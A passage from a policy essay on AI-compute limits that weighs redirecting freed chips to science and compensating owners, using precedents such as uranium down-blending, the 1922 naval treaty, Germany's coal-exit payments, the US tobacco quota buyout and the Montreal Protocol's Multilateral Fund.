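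Science is an appealing second use for the freed resources, because hardly anyone objects to better medicines and weather forecasts. The Institute for Progress mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as the kind of application that could use them. The amount science could use depends on what AI chips are good at.

Many traditional simulations use 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps and ruin the result. AI models work with much less precise arithmetic, so designers have devoted most of the chip to 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but at most 67 trillion 64-bit ones. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chips can do little more than 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a fiftieth of the H100's rate.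 The newest clusters, which also tend to carry the most debt, are therefore the least suited to this kind of science.

Some simulations need less precision. Programs that model the movements of molecules do most of their work in 32-bit arithmetic and already run well on GPUs. The European weather center ECMWF switched its main forecasts to 32-bit in 2021. Much of quantum chemistry and engineering still relies on 64-bit numbers, though programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many low-precision operations. This works best for programs that mostly multiply large matrices. Old code is another obstacle, because scientists wrote many of the big simulation programs over decades for ordinary processors, and moving one to GPUs can take a team several years.

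Narrow AI models fit the chips much better, since the chips were designed for this kind of arithmetic, but most of these models are small. DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold on 128 cores of its own AI chips in about 11 days. Its weather model GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, and one chip can then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is among the largest AI models for biology. It has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about 9 trillion DNA letters. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter puts its training at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit. An agreement meant to turn the clusters over to science would therefore have to exempt the models big enough to use them. Biology isn't automatically a safe use, either. The Institute for Progress cites research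 in which current models designed working viral genomes.

Even training Evo 2 would use very little of the available computing power. It would take about 175 chip-years at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to train Evo 2 more than 100,000 times a year.

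Public research programs are small by the same measure. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips roughly equal to H100s, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. In October 2025, the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Together the three would make up about 1.3 percent of the world's stock.

That comparison somewhat understates the share of freed chips that science could use, because a limit would free only the chips now used for restricted work. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers use less than half of the total. If a limit freed 3 million H100-equivalents, a tenfold expansion of the three public machines would take up most of them. Scientists could probably use that much computing, since public supercomputer programs regularly turn applicants away. But it would take years to adapt the software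 and train people to use it, and in the meantime the chips would be wearing out.

Someone would also have to pay about $53 billion a year to rent 3 million H100s at $2 an hour, almost six times the budget of the US National Science Foundation. The government could bargain, because an owner with an idle chip should accept anything above the cost of running it. Electricity for an H100, including its share of server and cooling power, costs roughly 11 cents an hour, which would bring the bill down to about $3 billion a year. That would be a bargain for science, but owners still couldn't repay their loans. Drug companies and weather services might pay more for part of the capacity, but they can already rent chips, and there is no sign that they want millions more at the current price.

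So inference would have to absorb most of the freed chips. Science could take a smaller but useful share, which might win over universities and patients' groups that otherwise have no reason to care about an AI treaty.

### Uranium and battlecruisers

Governments have converted restricted military assets to permitted uses before. In a 1993 deal that became known as Megatons to Megawatts, the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. Russian plants mixed each ton of weapons-grade uranium with about 30 tons of much less enriched uranium and shipped the mixture to the United States, where power stations used it as fuel. By the last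 delivery in 2013, the fuel had supplied around a tenth of US electricity for two decades, and Russia had earned about $17 billion.

Russia got paid for fuel that could no longer go into a bomb. It could in principle have enriched the diluted uranium again, but by then the uranium was in American reactors. The purchase largely paid for itself because utilities needed fuel anyway. But the US company that bought the uranium was privatized in 1998 and quarreled with Russia over terms as market prices fell, and Congress had to provide $325 million to keep the deal going.

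In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building most battleships and battlecruisers and to scrap many of those they had. But several navies had already spent heavily on half-built hulls, so the treaty let each country turn two of them into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons "in order to effect economy." The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in 1923, and Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead.

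In 1922, most admirals regarded carriers as support ships for the battle fleet. In December 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. The conversions had saved money and probably made the treaty easier for the navies to accept, but they had also turned the hulls into the type of ship that came to dominate the war at sea. The negotiators did limit this loophole by capping carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan. The treaty also achieved its main purpose, stopping the battleship race for more than a decade.

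A training cluster that switches to inference is much more like *Akagi* than like the uranium. The chips are unchanged, and the owner could switch them back to training with new software. The permitted work could also matter more than negotiators expect, for instance if inference helps to develop better AI, which a later section discusses.

Forethought calls the computing power that piles up during a pause "dry tinder." It criticizes Plan A, which restrains AI software while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed, the intelligence explosion would go about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040 than if it had never been delayed. A year's worth of progress might then take a couple of weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

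The AI Futures Project answers that each side should be able to destroy the other's new data centers if the deal fails. Forethought doubts that either would do it, because a country that caught its rival cheating would lose its own data centers in the exchange and might prefer to keep them and race. Forethought leans toward stopping the construction of chips and data centers first and letting software improve slowly. That would favor whoever already owns chips, whereas Plan A gives Nvidia and data center builders years of growth.

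Engineers may find a way to make redirecting less reversible. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop retrofits that would restrict a data center to inference, and a retrofit that nobody could undo would work more like diluting uranium. Owners would like this less than inspectors would. Chips that could return to training keep some of their value in case the ceiling rises or the agreement ends, which is part of what makes redirecting less expensive for a government to offer. A permanent retrofit would remove that possibility. Russia received $17 billion for permanently giving up the military value of its uranium.

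## Paying owners to close or give up assets

Closing a cluster takes away nearly all of its chips' value, more than a permanent retrofit does. Governments that want owners to close something permanently have often paid them to do it.

One argument for paying owners is that if a limit on frontier AI protects everyone, everyone should share the cost, not just the companies that happen to own chips at the time. Similarly, a city that needs a farmer's field for a reservoir buys the field, even though the farmer will drink the water too.

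Payment also speeds up closure. Owners who expect no compensation have strong reasons to lobby, sue and hide equipment, while an owner who has signed a contract can shut down within a month. Delay matters more for AI than for coal, because an AI company could train several generations of models during a two-year lawsuit, whereas a coal plant that kept running for those two years would add only a little to a century of emissions.

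Many coal plants sell their power under contracts that last 20 or 30 years and shield them from competition, so Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts*, call compensation for early closure a "pay-to-break" mechanism. They argue that the coal industry finds such compensation easier to accept than a carbon price. Data centers also have long contracts, and somebody has to pay to end them.

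Critics argue that governments overpay because owners know far more than officials about what their assets are worth, and that some of the money goes to owners who were about to close anyway. Germany's coal exit is a good test of both criticisms because the same law set payments for some plants by negotiation and for others by auction.

### Germany's deals with RWE and LEAG

Germany burns hard coal, which can be shipped long distances, and lignite, which holds so little energy per ton that companies burn it next to the mine. An August 2020 law requires power plants to stop burning both by 2038 at the latest. The government had considered closing plants without paying their owners but rejected this because it would interfere more with the owners' property rights, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023).

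The German government negotiated the closure of lignite plants directly with their owners. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of lignite capacity, so there were too few bidders for a real auction, and closing a plant also leaves the mine beside it without a customer. The government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion in a contract that included a clause against litigation.

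EU governments need the Commission's approval for most subsidies to companies. RWE argued that the money was damages for lost property, not a subsidy. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021 and doubted much of Germany's calculation. Germany had assumed that without the law the plants would run for another 48 to 70 years, although most of RWE's units dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Its model also used price forecasts from 2018, before EU carbon permits became much more expensive.

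Germany submitted a new calculation in December 2022. It counted only the profits that the nine RWE units due to close by March 2025 would have made up to the end of 2026. For each unit, consultants took the prices at which RWE could have sold its electricity in advance, subtracted the cost of lignite, carbon permits and running the plant, and discounted the result at 7.5 percent a year. The lost profits had a present value of about €2.2 billion, while the payment, spread over ten years, had a present value of about €1.7 billion. In December 2023, the Commission approved the payment as "necessary, appropriate and proportionate," according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*.

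Germany first justified the €2.6 billion with profits reaching decades into the future, then justified the same sum with profits that ended in 2026. Between the two calculations, the average German power price had risen from about €30 per megawatt-hour to €235, which made a few more years of operation look very valuable. The review did constrain the deal, since the Commission could have blocked a sum that Germany couldn't support. But the government and RWE seem to have agreed on the sum first and worked out the calculations to justify it later.

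If the government had paid RWE the book value of its units (what they cost minus the depreciation so far), it would have owed less than a quarter of what RWE got, leaving aside land and mines. By their closing dates, 14 of the 16 units would have had no book value left. The other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030.

LEAG's terms ended up more cautious. The Commission had noticed that unless LEAG expanded its mines, its lost profits might be worth less than the planned payment. Under the revised deal, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the government first covers the fixed costs of closing early, such as support for workers and extra work on the mines. It will calculate lost profits by formula when each plant closes, between 2028 and 2038, and the total cannot exceed €1.75 billion. The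 economy ministry expected about €1.2 billion to go on workers and mines and €550 million on lost profits, according to VCPost's *EU Pays Germany $ 1.9 Billion for LEAG's Coal Exit* (2024). Because the formula is applied at closing, the government does not have to forecast 2035 power prices now. The same approach would suit compensation for AI chips, whose future rents are even harder to forecast.

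### The hard-coal auctions

Hard-coal plants had enough owners to compete, so Germany held reverse auctions, in which the lowest bids win. Each owner submitted a sealed bid stating the payment per megawatt it would accept to close, and winners got what they had bid. The law pushed owners to bid early. It capped bids at €165,000 per megawatt in the first round and lowered the cap in steps to €89,000 in the last. If a round attracted too few bids, the oldest plant had to close without payment, and from 2027 the government could close any plant on those terms.

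The first round, in September 2020, worked well. Eleven plants with almost 4,800 megawatts won, at an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, less than half the cap, according to Frontier Economics' *Result of the first German coal phase-out auction are in*. By February 2023, Germany had bought out roughly 10,400 megawatts at about €67,000 per megawatt. The auctions had cost about €700 million in total, as Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen calculated in a study summarized in Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). RWE's deal works out at almost €300,000 per megawatt. Part of the difference is because lignite plants are cheap to run and therefore earn more, and because RWE was also losing its mines. But a fourfold gap is large enough to suggest that competition saved Germany some money.

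Three of the third through sixth auction rounds drew too few bids, according to Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*. Power prices had soared, so owners could earn more by running their plants than by accepting a capped payment to close them. The government temporarily let 12 plants return to the market. Srivastav and Zaehringer report that these plants made up 40 percent of the capacity the government had paid to close.

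### Whether the plants would have closed anyway

Germany probably paid for some closures that would have happened anyway. One RWE unit, Niederaußem D, closed at the end of 2020, and Germany claimed no lost profits for it in its calculation. In the first auction, winners had to shut down one month after the award, which gave an obvious advantage to owners who were already planning to close. One winner, the Moorburg plant in Hamburg, had opened only in 2015. Its owner would hardly have accepted so little for a five-year-old plant if it had been making good money.

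RWE's later behavior supports the same conclusion. In October 2022, it agreed to close its three newest big units in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra payment. The government let two older units run 15 months longer, at crisis prices, and argued that this made up for the loss. Even so, RWE probably wouldn't have given up eight years of running 3,000 megawatts for so little if it had expected much profit from the 2030s.

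The value of these payments also changed with the market. Many hard-coal plants looked like failing businesses in 2020, so paying to close them seemed wasteful. But by 2022 those plants would have been very profitable, and their owners would have run them at full capacity if the government hadn't paid to close them.

In the clearest cases, Germany did refuse to pay for closures that would have happened anyway. The companies Saale Energie and EnBW got nothing for their lignite units because the law didn't make those units close any earlier than planned. Germany also promised to cancel the carbon permits that closed plants no longer needed, so that other polluters couldn't use them. A chip buyout would need both kinds of rule. Chips last only a few years, so a government that buys five-year-old ones is mostly paying for hardware with little useful life left. And unless new chips are scarce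 or restricted, a company could spend the money from its old cluster on a new one.

### Who else gets paid

Owners received a small part of Germany's coal money. The government committed €40 billion to the four lignite regions, according to *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026). That is about eight times the total it promised RWE and LEAG and paid through the auctions. To help workers, European governments have relied most on early retirement. Early retirement suits an industry with many workers in their fifties, but it would do little for a 30-year-old data center technician.

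Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, looked at the same question worldwide and found 43 countries with a dated pledge to end coal power and 24 with policies to compensate companies, workers, regions or whole countries. Compensation in the 21 countries where they could estimate it totaled $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion). Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea account for over 95 percent of that. Every country with at least 20 gigawatts of coal power and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy, while countries with small fleets often paid nothing.

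About half of the total is international money, mostly for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa under agreements that don't break it down by use. Of the rest, about $66 billion goes to regional development, $23 billion to coal and power companies in six countries, and only $6 billion to unemployment benefits and retraining.

The paper's title calls compensation necessary, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Big coal users that made ambitious pledges also promised money, but that doesn't show they would have failed without it. Both the closures and the compensation are still promises. The central estimate for Indonesia is $55 billion, of which donors had committed $9 billion. Many of the closures are pledged for the 2030s and 2040s, so nobody knows yet how many the money will bring about.

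Faster coal phase-outs require more compensation. Governments plan to pay an average of $37.50 for each ton of carbon dioxide that early closure avoids, which is within the range of EU carbon prices over the five years before the study. At that rate, compensating China for a phase-out fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would cost about $2.2 trillion, and compensating India would cost about $1 trillion. For a 2°C target, the amounts would be $1.6 trillion and $0.8 trillion, which together are still more than 11 times all the coal compensation that Nacke and colleagues found.

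Compensating owners of AI chips looks expensive by both of the study's measures. Most countries are retiring aging coal plants, so the average payment per gigawatt is below the cost of a new plant. AI chips are mostly new, and their owners will want something closer to the purchase price. The study also found that no country spends more than 0.1 percent of its GDP a year from its own budget on coal compensation. For the United States, that share would be about $30 billion a year, which at 2025 prices would buy just under a million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

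### Cirebon-1

Rich countries have also tried to pay for early closures abroad. According to Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case* (2026), the Asian Development Bank launched its Energy Transition Mechanism in 2021 to retire coal plants early with public and private money, and Indonesia joined. The test case was Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt plant on Java that had opened in 2012 with a 30-year contract.

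The owners would keep the plant and get cheap financing in return for closing it early. Payne Institute's *ETMs Progress and Appear to Evolve* suggests this uses capital more efficiently than buying the plant outright. In December 2023, Indonesia and the ADB reached a provisional deal with the owners to close the plant almost seven years early, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia, ADB, owners agree to shutter first coal-fired power station early* (2023).

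Indonesia cancelled the early retirement of the Cirebon-1 coal plant two years later. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said the plant could run for many more years and was cleaner than older ones, according to Purba's *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted* (2025). The government would offer an older plant on Java instead. Replacing Cirebon-1 would also have taken about 3,600 megawatts of solar panels and a lot of batteries, according to an estimate in The Jakarta Post's *Govt backtracks on early retirement of Cirebon-1 coal plant* (2025). The international partnership behind the deal had grown from $20 billion to $21.8 billion by February 2026, but critics saw little progress, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia's coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (2026).

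An older plant has fewer years left to run, so buying it out costs less but also achieves less. Cirebon-1 had many years left, which made it both worth closing and expensive to close. Its owners had agreed in principle, but a large part of the problem was the cost of replacing the electricity, which a payment to the owners doesn't cover. A buyout of AI chips could run into the same problem if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on them.

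### The tobacco buyout

The United States once used a formula to set the price of a tobacco buyout, and the payments were generous. From the 1930s, the government kept tobacco prices up by limiting how much each farm could sell. The right to sell, called a quota, became an asset that owners could rent out. By 2002, about 57,000 farms grew tobacco, while some 359,000 other quota owners grew none and rented out their quotas. Demand was falling, and the government had cut the quotas for the two main types of tobacco by more than half since 1997.

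Most of the buyout bills in Congress offered owners $8 per pound of quota. This assumed that a quota would earn 40 cents a pound in rent forever, which at 5 percent interest is worth $0.40 / 0.05 = $8. But Kentucky quotas sold for $2.58 a pound in 2001, when annual rents averaged 62 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. At that price, buyers were counting on only about five more years of rent, because they could see that the program might not last.

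The 2004 tobacco quota buyout law paid quota owners $7 a pound, almost three times the Kentucky market price, and active growers another $3, based on 2002 quotas. Womach (2005), in *Tobacco Quota Buyout*, put the total at $9.6 billion over ten years. Cigarette makers and other tobacco companies paid for it, at about 5 cents a pack.

The buyout ended the limits on growing tobacco, the opposite of what an AI limit would do, and economists expected production to rise. Some health groups had supported the payments as part of a deal that would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Congress kept the payments but dropped the regulation, which didn't pass until 2009. A government that pays for an AI limit should put the payment and the limit in the same law and make each depend on the other.

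### What an AI chip is worth

The AI proposals contain almost nothing about paying owners to close or give up assets. The MIRI draft lets governments pay people who turn in chips early, but it sets no price. The pacing proposals from the AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress appear to have no rule for valuing clusters, budget for buying them, or method for choosing whose to buy. The rest of this section applies the lessons of coal and tobacco to chips, using invented numbers.

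A chip's value depends on how and when it is measured. Suppose a chip cost $30,000 two years ago and now earns its owner $10,000 a year after running costs. If the company writes off its chips evenly over six years, the book value is $20,000. Buyers of used chips expect the earnings to halve every year as better chips arrive, so to them four years of earnings, discounted at 10 percent a year, are worth about $16,000. The owner's lawyers assume a steady $10,000 for four years and get $31,700, much as the tobacco bills assumed that rents would last forever. Once the government announces a limit, the chip sells for $6,000, its value for permitted work.

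| Valuation rule | Payment for the same chip |
|---|---|
| Lost profit, by the owner's forecast | $31,700 |
| Book value | $20,000 |
| Market value before the announcement | $16,000 |
| Market value after the announcement | $6,000 |

Book value is easy to check, but it depends on accounting choices. If the company had written off its chips over five years, it would get $18,000. Market value before the announcement is probably the fairest basis, although the government would have to choose a date before rumors moved the price, and large clusters are rarely sold. The EU accepted lost profit as the measure for coal, but for AI it is the easiest measure to abuse, because a developer could claim the profits of a model that nobody has built. If the owner keeps the chip for inference, the actual loss is the difference between the two market values, or $10,000.

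### A small reverse auction

With an auction, the government doesn't need to know what each chip is worth. Suppose five companies own 20,000 chips each, and the government wants to retire 40,000 of the 100,000. Each company knows how much it would lose by giving up a chip and asks for somewhat more.

| Company | Actual loss per chip | Bid per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Elm | $7,000 | $9,500 |
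| Fir | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Hazel | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Oak | $20,000 | $21,000 |

Cedar and Elm win, and the government pays them $350 million for losses of $220 million. If it had negotiated with each privately, both could have claimed to be losing as much as Oak, and the bill might have reached $800 million.

Now suppose the government wants all 100,000 chips. No company can lose the auction, so none has a reason to bid low. To get Oak's chips, the government has to accept bids of at least $20,000 per chip, and the other four companies will ask for that much too. The government then pays $2 billion to cover losses of $1.08 billion.

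Auctions work best for reducing the stock of chips and badly for eliminating it, unless the government can threaten to close the remaining clusters without payment, as Germany did with hard coal plants. The government would have to be able to defend such closures in court, where owners of German nuclear plants have won compensation. Competition would also be weak if a few cloud companies owned most of the chips. Germany didn't auction lignite closures because ownership was similarly concentrated.

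The government also has to decide what it is buying. If each of Cedar's chips does a quarter of the work of an H100, its bid of $8,000 per chip is $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Germany adjusted its bids for emissions, and two-thirds of the capacity that won the first round was in modern plants, which ran more often and so emitted more in total. Srivastav and Zaehringer think this favored the wrong plants, since older ones emit more per unit of electricity. The argument for the German approach is that closing a plant that hardly runs avoids few emissions. For AI, bids per H100-equivalent would be a sensible start, perhaps with a bonus for large clusters, which can train a frontier model fastest.

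A falling cap on compensation would suit chips, because they lose value each year. But the caps in Germany's coal-closure auctions fell on a fixed schedule while power prices rose, and bidders stayed away. A cap tied to the current rental price of an H100 could rise if demand for AI surged.

### When to pay

Germany brought closed power plants back because it was short of power. This suggests that an AI agreement should pay owners to destroy their chips, or at least to store them under foreign inspection, rather than to switch them off. A country would be most tempted to bring its chips back when it suspected a rival of cheating, which is also when keeping them off would matter most to the agreement.

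If the government pays on delivery, once inspectors have certified that the chips are gone, the owner can repay its lenders at once. Paying over several years lets the government stop if a company breaks the rules, for instance by hiding a second cluster. This threat weakens with each payment. A company owed $10,000 per chip in five equal installments has only $4,000 per chip left to lose after the third. Larger payments at the end would help. Germany's coal-closure payments to RWE rise this way, from €173 million a year for 2020 to 2023 to €318 million a year for 2024 to 2029. But delay makes the compensation worth less to the owner, and RWE's €2.6 billion had a present value of only €1.7 billion.

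Owners of tobacco quotas could get their money sooner by selling their future payments to a bank. A chip owner that did the same would have no payments left to forfeit if it broke the rules. The government could make the bank's claim lapse if the owner broke the rules, but then the bank would pay the owner much less for the claim. One compromise is to pay off the lenders when the chips are delivered and hold back the shareholders' part, since shareholders can replace the managers who decide whether to cheat.

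## International funds and profits from substitutes

A buyout gives an owner a reason to comply only until the last payment arrives. A limit on frontier AI might have to last for decades, through changes of government and falling chip prices, so it would need supporters who keep benefiting from it. A reluctant state that is paid for each year of compliance loses the next payment if it leaves. A company that has built factories for a permitted substitute will lobby to keep the old product banned, because repeal would bring back cheaper competition.

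The best evidence for this view is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined it, and it has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

### How the treaty won over China and India

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded plastic foam. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level.

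China and India stayed out anyway. Few of their people owned a refrigerator yet, and they didn't want to depend on Western companies for expensive substitutes. They also had a lot of leverage, because their roughly two billion people could have used 600,000 tons of CFCs a year without exceeding 0.3 kilograms each, when the whole world used about a million tons.

In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had made funding a condition of joining, though the treaty's trade rules also put pressure on them.

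### Paying the extra cost

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, rich countries pay into the Fund on the scale that sets their UN dues, and the Fund covers "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. Incremental cost is the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists such costs, including patents, new equipment, retraining and, for a limited period, more expensive raw materials. It also lists the cost of closing a chemical plant early, subject to cutoff dates, but only if no new or converted plant replaces it. Evaluators also consider any savings from the change.

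Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of new equipment and $100,000 of training. The new coolant costs $150,000 more a year, and the new production line saves $100,000 a year in electricity. The Fund counts both for two years, so the incremental cost is $800,000 + $100,000 + $300,000 − $200,000, or $1 million. If a company from a rich country owns 40 percent of the factory, the Fund pays $600,000. The treaty's expert panel assumes that foreign ownership reduces funding for manufacturing by 15 percent overall, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). An AI fund with the same ownership rule would pay nothing for an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, regardless of the company's losses.

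A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Fund. Its decisions need a two-thirds vote and a majority in each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. Without the second condition, the seven donors would need only three recipients to reach the ten votes that make two-thirds. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls the equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations." The recipients could trust the Fund more because the donors couldn't rewrite its rules on their own.

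### What the Fund has cost

By the end of 2025, countries had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, and it had disbursed $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. At 2025 prices, $3.90 billion would buy about 125,000 H100s, or 0.6 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Fund could be this small because it mostly paid factories to change the chemicals they used, and the factories went on selling refrigerators. A fund that had to replace AI developers' expected profits would need far more money.

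Donors and recipients bargain over the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years. It rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, according to the fund. For 2027–2029, the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations. In November 2026, the parties met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to AllAfrica. The $695 million is 41 to 57 percent of the panel's estimate.

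The donors had some reason to doubt the estimate. In July they complained that the panel had used countries' maximum permitted consumption instead of their actual consumption, and that past overestimates had left a lot of money unspent. In 2025, the Fund approved projects worth $138 million (Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025)), compared with $322 million for a third of the three-year budget. Recipients answered that their needs are growing. Whoever is right, a state that gives up AI chips in return for annual support can't count on donors to keep paying what the experts recommend.

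### Closing the CFC plants

Converting refrigerator factories reduces demand for CFCs, but CFC producers can look for new customers. So the Fund also paid for the chemical plants to close. In March 1999, its committee promised China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010, and in November it promised India $82 million to do the same. Both agreements set annual production limits that fell over time. India could make about 22,600 tons in 1999, half that in 2005, and nothing from 2010.

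The Fund paid in annual installments. Auditors visited the plants and compared reported output with sales records and raw materials used, since a plant that bought more raw materials than its reported output required was probably making more than it reported. If the country had stayed under its ceiling, the committee released the next installment. The schedule worked well enough that China ended production in 2007 and India in 2008, except for small amounts for asthma inhalers. AI inspectors could similarly compare the work a data center reports with the electricity it uses.

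Many Chinese companies had switched from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and in 2013 the Fund promised China up to $385 million more to stop making HCFCs by 2030. Then in 2018, atmospheric scientists discovered that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where someone had evidently started making it again years after the last audit of the old plants. The Fund had paid the known producers to close their plants, but that couldn't stop a new producer from starting. Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

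The CFCs leaked slowly enough for governments to respond, but a secret AI cluster could do damage before anyone measured the effects. An AI fund would therefore have to keep paying for inspections long after it finished compensating owners.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

The American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975, a year after two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The company looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, because the candidates cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

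By the mid-1980s, DuPont was selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly 2 percent of its revenue. The basic patents had expired long before, and many companies made the same chemicals at thin margins. In September 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. Three US senators had reminded its chairman of the 1975 promise, and on March 4, 1988, he told them that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. On March 15, an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern latitudes where most people live. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

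Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain DuPont's support for CFC controls mainly by profit. Regulation would replace CFCs, a cheap commodity, with expensive products that few companies could make, and DuPont was well placed to make them. An international agreement also suited DuPont better than an American law, which would have left the rest of the market to European producers. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives the science more weight and is skeptical that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes. DuPont's British rival ICI was also developing the main replacement for the CFC in car air conditioners, yet it resisted controls for longer.

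The dates support Parson on the final decision, since DuPont's commercial prospects can't have changed much in those three weeks. They are weaker evidence about 1986, when DuPont also had to consider that the US government might regulate CFCs on its own. By March 1988, the Senate had approved a treaty that would halve the market, so acting on the science meant giving up the remaining half of a business that made up 2 percent of DuPont's sales. An AI company whose investors have paid for future frontier models would have much more to lose, and might judge the same quality of evidence very differently.

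Producers could also profit from regulation before the substitutes were ready. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers free rights to make the remaining CFCs, in proportion to what they had made in 1986. Prices would rise as supply shrank, and the agency estimated that producers could gain between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion by 2000. In response, Congress taxed CFCs, starting at $1.37 a pound in 1990, which was more than the most common CFCs had sold for. A government that made computing power scarce could also use a tax to recover part of the owners' gains and put the money into a transition fund.

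### Shutting non-members out of the market

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the substances to non-members. The original text also provided for a ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

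Barrett (2003) argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that these rules made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country could save $10 million a year by staying out, and it makes $30 million a year from trade that the treaty restricts. If members account for a fifth of that trade, staying out would lose it $6 million, so it stays out. If they account for half, it would lose $15 million, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice once members account for more than a third of the trade, and each new member brings the remaining countries closer to that threshold.

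A threat to suspend trade rights works best when nobody has to carry it out. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties did not suspend any member's trade rights until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs.

The MIRI draft would let only members own large numbers of AI chips, which would put similar pressure on outsiders to join. That pressure could work on a country that imports its chips, but it would be much weaker on China, which is building its own supply, and on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips. Those two would have to agree before a trade ban could push other countries to join.

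The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act on CFCs. Barrett cites official American estimates that cutting them would cost about $21 billion and, even if no other country made cuts, bring benefits worth more than a trillion dollars, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A country that stopped frontier AI development by itself would avoid the danger from its own systems, but it would still be exposed to other countries' systems and would give up its lead.

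### What Plan A offers companies and other states

Plan A would offer benefits to both companies and governments. In *Introducing Plan A (2026)*, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models under a rising capability ceiling, and everyone in the world can use the results. Other countries agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the models, and a share of the wealth AI produces.

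China has reason to sign because it worries about losing control of AI, as America does, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be better than losing. The scenario's growth would also pay for a citizens' dividend that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A government that believed this forecast would probably take the deal, but if it expected ordinary growth, it would be accepting immediate inspections in return for a share of wealth that may never exist.

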